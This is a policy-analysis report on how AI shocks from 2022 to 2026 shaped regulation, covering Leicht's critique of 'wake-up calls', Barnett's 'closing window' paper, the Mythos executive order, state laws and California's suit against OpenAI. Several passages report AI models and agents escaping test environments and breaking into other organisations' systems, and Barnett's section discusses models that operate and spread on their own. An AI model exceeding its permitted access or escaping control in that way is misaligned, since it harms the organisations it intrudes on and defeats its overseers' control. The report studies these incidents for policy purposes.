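The policy scores are governments' own ratings of their progress, from 1 to 5, and they cover planning and education as well as law. Floods also have no manufacturer to blame. Still, the scores are better evidence about the typical disaster than a few famous laws, and they suggest that most shocks are followed by little reform.

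### Leicht's case against waiting for a wake-up call

Some advocates propose AI policies that no legislature would pass today and expect an alarming event to change that. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht thinks this is a large risk. He compares these advocates to the French military planners of the 1930s, who took Germany's growing aggression seriously and responded by strengthening the Maginot Line, which the German army went around in 1940.

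His first worry is that no useful warning will come. As developers add safeguards, casual troublemakers may be unable to do much harm with AI, and the first to get past the safeguards may be determined groups able to do a lot. Near misses would not provide the warning either, because few people hear about a test that catches a dangerous model before release or a suspicious supplier who refuses to ship a pathogen. Job losses might be just as easy to overlook if companies hire a little less each year.

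He also expects people to find out too late that AI was involved. A cyberattack planned with a model can look like the work of a skilled human gang, and politicians would respond by tightening network security. After a pandemic, investigators might need years to trace the pathogen, as the long argument over the origin of Covid suggests. By then the public would want to forget the pandemic, and AI would have advanced.

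The first shock to get wide attention may also concern the wrong problem. Leicht's example is a deepfake video that causes a stock market panic. Lawmakers might then regulate video platforms and feel that they had dealt with AI. A sudden wave of unemployment would bring unions and employers into the policy debate, and they may distrust the specialists who now work on frontier models. Leicht thinks a second, more relevant shock will have much less effect once parties have taken positions and passed laws.

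*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel where Andrew Strait of UK AISI said that harm to children from chatbots is hard to detect because the conversations are private. He said it took whistleblowers and companies' internal studies to produce enough evidence for action on social media. Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, said the biggest event is not always the one that leads to regulation, because timing, media reaction and the combination of several shocks also matter.

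### How the drug cases bear on his argument

The history of drug law supports some of Leicht's points, but it suggests that his claim about near misses is too strong. Thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States, because Kelsey had refused to approve it. The FDA counts 17 affected births there, among women whose doctors had received the drug for trials, compared with thousands abroad. Congress still acted, but Americans could see what the same pills had done in other countries. If a company caught a dangerous AI model in testing, there would be no victims in any country.

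Late discovery of thalidomide's harm did not prevent legislation either. The drug had been on sale in West Germany for about four years when Lenz identified it as the cause of malformations in babies, and the American law followed within a year. But the malformations were distinctive and the drug was still in use. A single cyberattack leaves less evidence, and if investigators took four years to find the part AI played, the model involved would be long out of date.

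The cases support his concern about the wrong problem and show that it applies to prepared solutions as well as to shocks. Kefauver's bill was about prices, but the law that passed was about safety and effectiveness. The 1933 drafters had concentrated on labels, advertising and adulteration, and had to add the new-drug clause in a hurry. If advocates write an AI bill in advance, a crisis would probably change its purpose.

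Congress had more than one chance to regulate drugs. It passed major laws in 1906, 1938 and 1962, each after a scandal or disaster and each building on the one before. The 1938 law allowed Kelsey to hold back thalidomide. But Leicht is right in practice about having only one chance, because the laws came 32 and 24 years apart. If AI laws came at similar intervals, the first would have to cover decades of new models.

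Leicht still accepts that shocks can help good policy, but he wants advocates to depend on them less and prepare for them better, by building wider alliances and learning to identify quickly when AI has contributed to a harm. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) reaches a compatible view from studies of Kingdon's theory. He finds that successful advocates define the problem persuasively, have a feasible solution before the problem gets attention and adapt to circumstances they cannot control.

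In both drug cases, much of this groundwork came from inside the regulator. FDA officials helped write the 1933 bill. In 1937, nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the elixir, and they and their helpers recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The agency's head then used the episode to explain what the law lacked. Twenty-five years later, FDA staff wrote the safety provisions for Kefauver. An AI testing institute could similarly trace harm to a model and draft the remedy, if it still had experienced staff when the crisis came.

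### When restraint stops being technically possible

A law can also come too late to work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that favours an international halt to frontier development. In this paper, he argues that governments should keep the option of stopping AI, but not that they should stop it now.

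The paper's argument depends on how restraint would work. Barnett assumes an international agreement that bans training runs above a set amount of computation. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that makes the limit easier to get around, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

He focuses on training because training a model is much easier to police than running one. Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. A model that is dangerous to run, or that can help build a dangerous successor, is therefore very hard to contain once it exists.

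Barnett sorts 15 ways of losing control into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Defeating the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new ways of building models or of running them for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of restrictions on research | |
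| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and spread on its own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a less favourable balance of world power | Companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Five of the 15 are almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical. Researchers cannot unlearn a better training method, for example. Three of the four reversible ones are political. A government that refuses inspections this year, for instance, can accept them next year.

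Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The estimates Barnett cites run from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is how long Congress spent on the drug law of 1938. A limit on training would have to fall as the computation required fell, until it covered groups of chips too small and numerous for governments to find. The estimates vary too widely for anyone to say when that would happen.

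Barnett admits that the other pathways have no visible point of no return either. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until a developer has trained it. He concludes that governments should act early, starting with steps such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report on their models' capabilities. He considers the burden of these steps small compared with what they would preserve.

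This reasoning is hard to test. If the point of no return is invisible, advocates can always say that it is close, and a government that acts will never learn whether it acted too soon. The reversibility ratings are one researcher's judgements and carry no probabilities. Tracking chips may cost little, but the regime it prepares for would restrict research, which would be a serious loss if the feared models turned out to be manageable. The argument is most convincing about models that already exist, because software is easy to copy and it is hard to prove that no copies remain.

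Much ordinary oversight would outlast this technical window. Barnett says his analysis applies less to systems based on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety frameworks, because these systems require less assurance. California, for example, could still fine a developer for hiding an incident long after a worldwide limit on training had become unenforceable.

### If the two windows do not overlap

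Barnett's plan is hard to reconcile with Birkland's focusing events. Legislators usually act after visible harm, but limits on training have to be in force before anyone builds the model that could do the worst harm. If legislators act only after such a model causes a catastrophe, the model will already exist and people may have copied it. Governments would then have to police the use of AI, which could mean monitoring even small groups of chips, or concentrate on defences such as vaccines and stronger computer security.

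The windows can overlap only if something less than a catastrophe opens the political one. The trigger might be a smaller accident, harm in another country, as with thalidomide, or a demonstration of what a model can do, as the response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 suggests. Leicht thinks the public will miss or misread these signals.

The political window could instead open too early. After a scare, lawmakers might pass rules for that year's models and then lose interest, as Downs would expect, before anyone knew whether the rules addressed the main danger. The law would then have to survive several changes of government before it was needed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in 43 role-playing exercises in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. Policy in the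 games tended to be slow and reactive, and American elections disrupted long-term strategy. These are the impressions of three people who ran the games, so they are weaker evidence than the historical record.

Governments can pass some of the measures needed to restrain AI without waiting for an AI disaster. The Chip Security Act, for example, would require tracking of exported chips because its supporters want to keep them out of China. Barnett's plan also requires knowing where the chips are, as its first step. He would go further and have new chips stop working unless they could securely confirm their location. He would also want China to accept comparable checks, but a law aimed against China makes those harder to negotiate.

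## What did the AI shocks of 2022 to 2026 change in policy?

Four events since late 2022 have made governments reconsider frontier models, even though AI has not yet caused a disaster as visible as the drug poisonings of 1937. They are the release of ChatGPT, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, a series of safety incidents at AI companies, and the American midterm elections of November 2026. The last three happened under a president who had promised to remove AI rules, so they test whether events can change the policy of a government that opposes regulation.

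### ChatGPT and the failure of SB 1047

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release harmed nobody, but it let millions of people try a capable AI model, and politicians began to ask what later models might do. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that organisations worried about frontier AI saw a policy window and worked hard to use it.

The least demanding measures came first. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems for safety and security before releasing them to the public. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October, and Britain and the United States founded AI testing institutes in November. The EU had proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, but negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act came into force in August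 2024.

California tried to go further than the federal government. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it.

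The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and size, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom then asked experts for advice, which led to the California report on frontier AI by Bommasani and colleagues. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents but dropped those on shutdown and audits.

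Two months after the veto, Leicht argued that the political opportunity had been too small for the rules advocates wanted. Those rules addressed dangers that had not yet appeared, so companies would bear the costs immediately while the public would see no benefit for years. Advocates also had to describe the dangers vividly to win support. Some politicians concluded that AI would soon help people make pathogens, and the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited.

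Leicht also thought safety advocates' alliances had hurt them. In Europe they helped to save a very large law whose other parts were unpopular with industry and the right. In California they had the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which opponents could accuse of simply wanting to slow AI down. The campaign against SB 1047 had also brought together critics who would be ready to oppose the next bill. Leicht would have preferred to use the opportunity to build, fund and legally protect testing institutes, which met far less resistance.

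Later events support only part of Leicht's argument. Trump revoked Biden's order seven weeks after Leicht warned that it was in danger. But opponents in California did not stop SB 53, and the earlier fight over SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by showing legislators what the governor would not sign. Leicht's preferred alternative was vulnerable too, since the White House could ignore CAISI in June 2026 almost as easily as it had revoked the order. Congress had never given the centre the legal protection he recommended.

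### Claude Mythos and the order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Finding such flaws could help defenders repair software or criminals break into it. Anthropic at first limited access to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. The administration wanted federal agencies to check their networks with Mythos, and it sped up the AI policy work Wiles was leading.

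Some officials wanted much more than access to models. An early, unsigned draft of the order would have required vetting before release, Tom's Hardware reports, and some in the administration publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". By late May, the draft made participation voluntary. Companies could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other partners received it, and the text already ruled out licensing.

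The White House invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign this draft, then cancelled the signing at the last minute. Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had campaigned against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

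He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change Lennett found was that a 90-day period had been cut to 30 days, a concession the overnight campaign seems to have won for developers. Officials had already given up mandatory vetting before the campaign, so it does not explain why the order is voluntary.

Under the order's text, which the White House published, the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and choose those partners together with the government. Because the tests measure only hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

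The bar on licensing is narrow. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. It does not forbid officials from using other laws to stop a release, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force Anthropic's newest models off the market.

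### What agencies did by the deadlines

The order gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late unless agencies had already formed it without a public announcement.

The testing framework was due after 60 days, on 1 August, and the classified tests were due the same day. On 3 August an official said that agencies had finished the framework on time, but declined to say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether the classified tests were ready.

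People who attended White House briefings described the framework to the press. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Models under review would stay in high-security environments that keep detailed records of who used them. Several agencies would share the work, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product. Testing these versions gives a better picture of what customers will receive but leaves developers less time to fix problems.

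Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This is a large gap because a developer cannot recall an open model, which makes testing before release more important than it is for a closed one. On 4 August, officials told companies they were considering extending coverage to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent edits to a draft in late July. Other companies knew much less. The administration told those at the briefing that it would not publish the text, and Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms that were not there might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the secrecy "baffling".

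### Voluntary review or licensing?

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to release them to everyone but held back at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from this, and from the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier, that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center leans towards the Democrats, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view in June.

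The evidence for this is good but comes from only one summer. OpenAI publicly attributed the delay to the government, and it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would have happened if it had refused. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

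A normal licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. OpenAI had none of these, so it was probably in a weaker position than a licence applicant. The arrangement also allows officials to show favouritism, because they help choose who gets a model early. The Center imagines a president who gives only one party's national committee access before an election. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, but the public would have no list of trusted partners to check.

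### The bills that followed the summer's incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These disclosures led to much more radical bills than Mythos had.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)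 reports that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and that a court could dissolve an offending company, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

The bill's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. According to a summary reported by MeriTalk, the bill covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Crowell & Moring lists further criteria, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Some models had already entered secured systems without authorisation by September, so the bill might ban systems that companies already had as well as future ones, depending on how the criteria combine.

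The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but it gave other Democrats a starting point. Michigan's newly elected senator, Abdul El-Sayed, later based his own plan on it.

In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, defines superintelligence by its ability to get around the human authorities responsible for national security, and would have the state monitor the resources needed to build it. Mondaq (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords separately proposed a "kill switch", a last-resort power for ministers to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services or human life. Burnham's government, which was asking companies for voluntary transparency, rejected the kill switch. The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that other countries would still develop and misuse such systems. That objection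 is fair, but it applies less to an emergency power over data centres in Britain than to a national ban.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded with a promise from the industry, the accord of 29 September. Musk signed it for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Its commitments to internal checks, outside audits and board oversight fit the summer's events better than the June order does. For instance, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

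The accord leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company could hire a friendly auditor, agree on an easy test and still keep its promise. The signatories accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Giving legislators that statement to quote to the signatories may prove to be the accord's most useful effect. But Trump argued at the time that the companies should police themselves.

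Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, and none of them runs CAISI or its parent agency.

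The force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, says the force will also look at how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better "using existing authorities". That wording suggests the White House was not planning to ask Congress for new powers. Clayton, whom Reuters calls Trump's AI czar, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

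The administration's new vocabulary may complicate later laws. According to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, federal agencies for now use "super intelligence" for everything the law defines as artificial intelligence. The Sanders bill uses almost the same word for systems it would ban as too dangerous to build. Trump also told his science adviser to send Congress a new legal definition within 60 days.

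### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Crowell & Moring reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races.

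The exit poll is limited evidence of demand for frontier regulation because it asked about AI and data centres together. Voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about cyberattacks would give the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still mostly voted Republican. The election was mainly about the economy and Trump, according to CBS News (2026).

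In an October survey cited by National Law Review (2026), 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. Those voters did not choose their representatives on that issue alone, but a new member of Congress has little reason to fear losing their support by voting for an AI safety bill.

### Plans for the new Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will control committee hearings and subpoenas, which Trump cannot veto. Senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies could ignore that request in 2026, but ignoring it will be riskier once those Democrats can compel testimony.

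The new House caucus on AI also plans to act as a rapid-response group. According to Lau and colleagues, when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, members will use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find the cause and advise Congress. This might reduce the danger Leicht raised, that people find out too late that AI was involved.

Members of both parties have many bills ready or in preparation.

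| Sponsor | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Cantwell, likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee | Framework of six principles | Set enforceable safety standards, with independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports |
| Mark Warner, possible chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | SAFE AI Act | Have NIST lead the testing of models, and prohibit software for bypassing safety controls |
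| Ted Lieu, House Democrat | AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the homeland security secretary order it in some catastrophes |
| Lori Trahan, House Democrat | CLAIM Act (draft) | Make developers liable when AI does harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person |
| Ro Khanna, House Democrat | Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist |
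| Josh Hawley, Republican, and Chris Murphy, Democrat, both senators | AI Agent Accountability Act | Allow lawsuits against developers and operators over hacking by AI agents |

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in November. He wants whistleblower protection and federal fines for developers who violate independently verified safety standards.

Democrats differ widely in these proposals on how to regulate AI. Some would license AI companies or give them federal charters, as banks have, while others would rely on lawsuits or taxes. They also have not agreed on a committee to settle the matter. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not stated a position.

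Even if Democrats voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and a veto would be almost impossible to override. National Law Review expects oversight and targeted measures, most likely on children's online safety and chip exports. It thinks a comprehensive law may not pass before the 2028 elections unless there is a major AI incident. It also suggests the defeat might lead Republicans to reconsider their resistance. So far they have done so on chips, where Nvidia's scandal also weakened the opposition, but not clearly on safety rules for American developers.

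### Testing Leicht's forecast of a brief window

At the start of 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) forecast deadlock until the midterms, a short opportunity for legislation once the new Congress met, and then a presidential campaign that would end that opportunity around late 2027. Events have begun to test this forecast. If it is right, Congress will have less than a year to legislate.

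He correctly predicted that Congress would not pass a comprehensive AI law before the election. He reasoned that Democrats could get better terms by waiting, and since the election Trahan has asked for more in the FRONTIER Act. He was also right that Alex Bores would lose his New York primary and that the results would be weak evidence of which AI policy voters wanted.

But Leicht expected little else to happen in policy before the midterms, and Mythos proved him wrong. Within seven months the White House had written a testing scheme, taken one company's models off the market and delayed another's. His forecast was about bargaining in Congress and did not account for a new model that frightened the Treasury and the intelligence agencies.

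The window cannot open before January 2027, so it is too early to judge that part of Leicht's prediction. He argues that after an election, more lawmakers want to have acted on a subject voters care about, and fewer benefit from leaving it unresolved. The exit polls and the number of bills fit this. He also thought Trump would probably sign a bill, because vetoing a rare consensus would embarrass Vice President JD Vance during Vance's presidential campaign. But a Democratic bill with four Republican votes would hardly count as a consensus, and Vance could present a veto of it as resistance to the other party.

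Two developments make a bargain harder than Leicht assumed. He expected the deal to include federal preemption of state laws, because that is what the industry wants most. Most Democratic proposals now let states go further than federal law, so companies would have less reason to support a compromise. The presidential campaign has also started early. Possible contenders such as Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, were publishing AI plans in September 2026, a year before Leicht expected candidates to take up the subject. A candidate who promises strict rules may not want a moderate law to settle the issue first.

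Leicht worried that a few ambitious defectors could stop a bill when majorities are thin. Democrats hold 259 House seats, so a few defectors could not stop a bill there, but they still could in the Senate.

### How far events moved the Trump administration

The table compares the responses to the four events. Times run from the event to each measure.

| Event | Most demanding proposal in the United States | What governments adopted | Time taken | Position in early December 2026 |
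|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | SB 1047 in California | Developers' promises, Biden's order, testing institutes, the EU's AI Act | 8, 11, 12 and 20 months | Trump has revoked the order; the institutes and the EU law remain; California has the milder SB 53 |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Mandatory vetting in an early draft order | Order on voluntary access, then an unpublished framework | 2 and 4 months | Both remain, with no law behind them |
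| Safety incidents, from July 2026 | Ban on superintelligence and a pause | Voluntary accord and a task force | About 2 months | The task force is due to report in February 2027 |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | Binding standards, audits and liability | No federal safety law yet | | The new Congress meets in January 2027 |

The Trump administration changed course quickly. In January 2025 it abolished a requirement to report safety tests to the government. By October 2026 it was asking for access to models before release and had obtained promises of outside audits from six companies. Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the June order as a continuation of the promises Biden obtained in 2023, with more emphasis on cybersecurity. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely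 to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules.

The administration accepted more control over AI but not rules that would bind it or the industry in advance. Officials could stop a release that alarmed them, and companies could choose whether to offer tests and audits. Neither the June order nor the accord created a legal duty for developers or a public standard that officials had to follow.

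The response also varied with the kind of danger. Mythos threatened banks and government networks, and the administration reacted with classified tests and, in June, a forced withdrawal. The later incidents raised the question of whether companies could control their own models, and led to a promise and a study. This suggests that an administration opposed to regulation acts most forcefully when a shock threatens something it already wants to protect, though two cases are not enough to be sure. By September the companies were cooperating more closely with the White House and an election was a few weeks away, and either could also explain the milder response.

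Hostility to regulation does not explain why there is still no federal law. Congress passed none after ChatGPT's release under Biden, who wanted safeguards, and a Democratic governor vetoed California's SB 1047. Trump changed how presidential power was used, moving from compulsory reports to voluntary access. A larger shock might bring back the mandatory vetting that his officials considered in the spring, since they got as far as drafting it. But they could impose vetting by executive order only if they found an existing statute that allowed it, and a later president could cancel the order in a day.

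## Can states, other countries or private bodies fill the gap?

Frontier developers face some outside scrutiny even without a federal law. California has a safety statute in force, the European Union can fine developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators test models when companies let them. How well each of these can substitute for federal oversight depends on what it can require developers to do, what information it can get, and who can end it.

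### What California and New York require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, archived by AGORA, turns AI companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk and how it protects the model's weights. When a developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Companies may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

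New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, bring the law close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

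The table compares the two laws, using the amended RAISE text from the New York State Legislature.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models and companies covered | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
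| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Can officials add reporting duties? | No, the legislature has to | Yes, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can |
| Charge on developers to pay for oversight | None | Large developers share the cost |

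New York's design is the sturdier of the two because its new office can update its reporting rules without waiting for the legislature, and its funding does not depend on the yearly state budget the way an ordinary agency's does. But neither state can test a model itself. Officials mostly see what developers choose to write down, and the incident reports are confidential.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify, unless the damage is enormous or the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

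The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's limit of 3 per cent of turnover, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

Illinois's new frontier law requires outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments by CSIS, a Washington think tank. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while those that mirror industry practice have become law. Following industry practice makes the laws easier to pass, but it also ties their standards to what the companies were already willing to do.

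Supporters defend this modest approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), takes a similar view but recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some of the Carnegie report's contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the incident reports.

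### California's case against OpenAI

California's first major action against a frontier developer relied on older laws. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

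Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and of creating a public nuisance through the testing itself. In California, a public nuisance is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any profits from that conduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the orders probably matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

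The investigation has already used legal powers to uncover incidents that were not public. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company has not answered detailed questions about the incidents. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

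California also has a financial interest in the AI companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, and Governor Gavin Newsom still signed two more bills on AI safeguards. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom also ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control. A downturn in the industry could make later officials more cautious about regulating it.

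### The preemption fight

Congress or a court can block a state law. A president cannot repeal one by executive order, but can sue the state or try to withhold federal money.

Trump's allies first tried to block state AI rules through Congress. A budget bill in the summer of 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on such rules, proposed by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. The moratorium would have taken funding from states that enforced them, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, moved to delete the moratorium, and the Senate agreed in July by 99 votes to 1.

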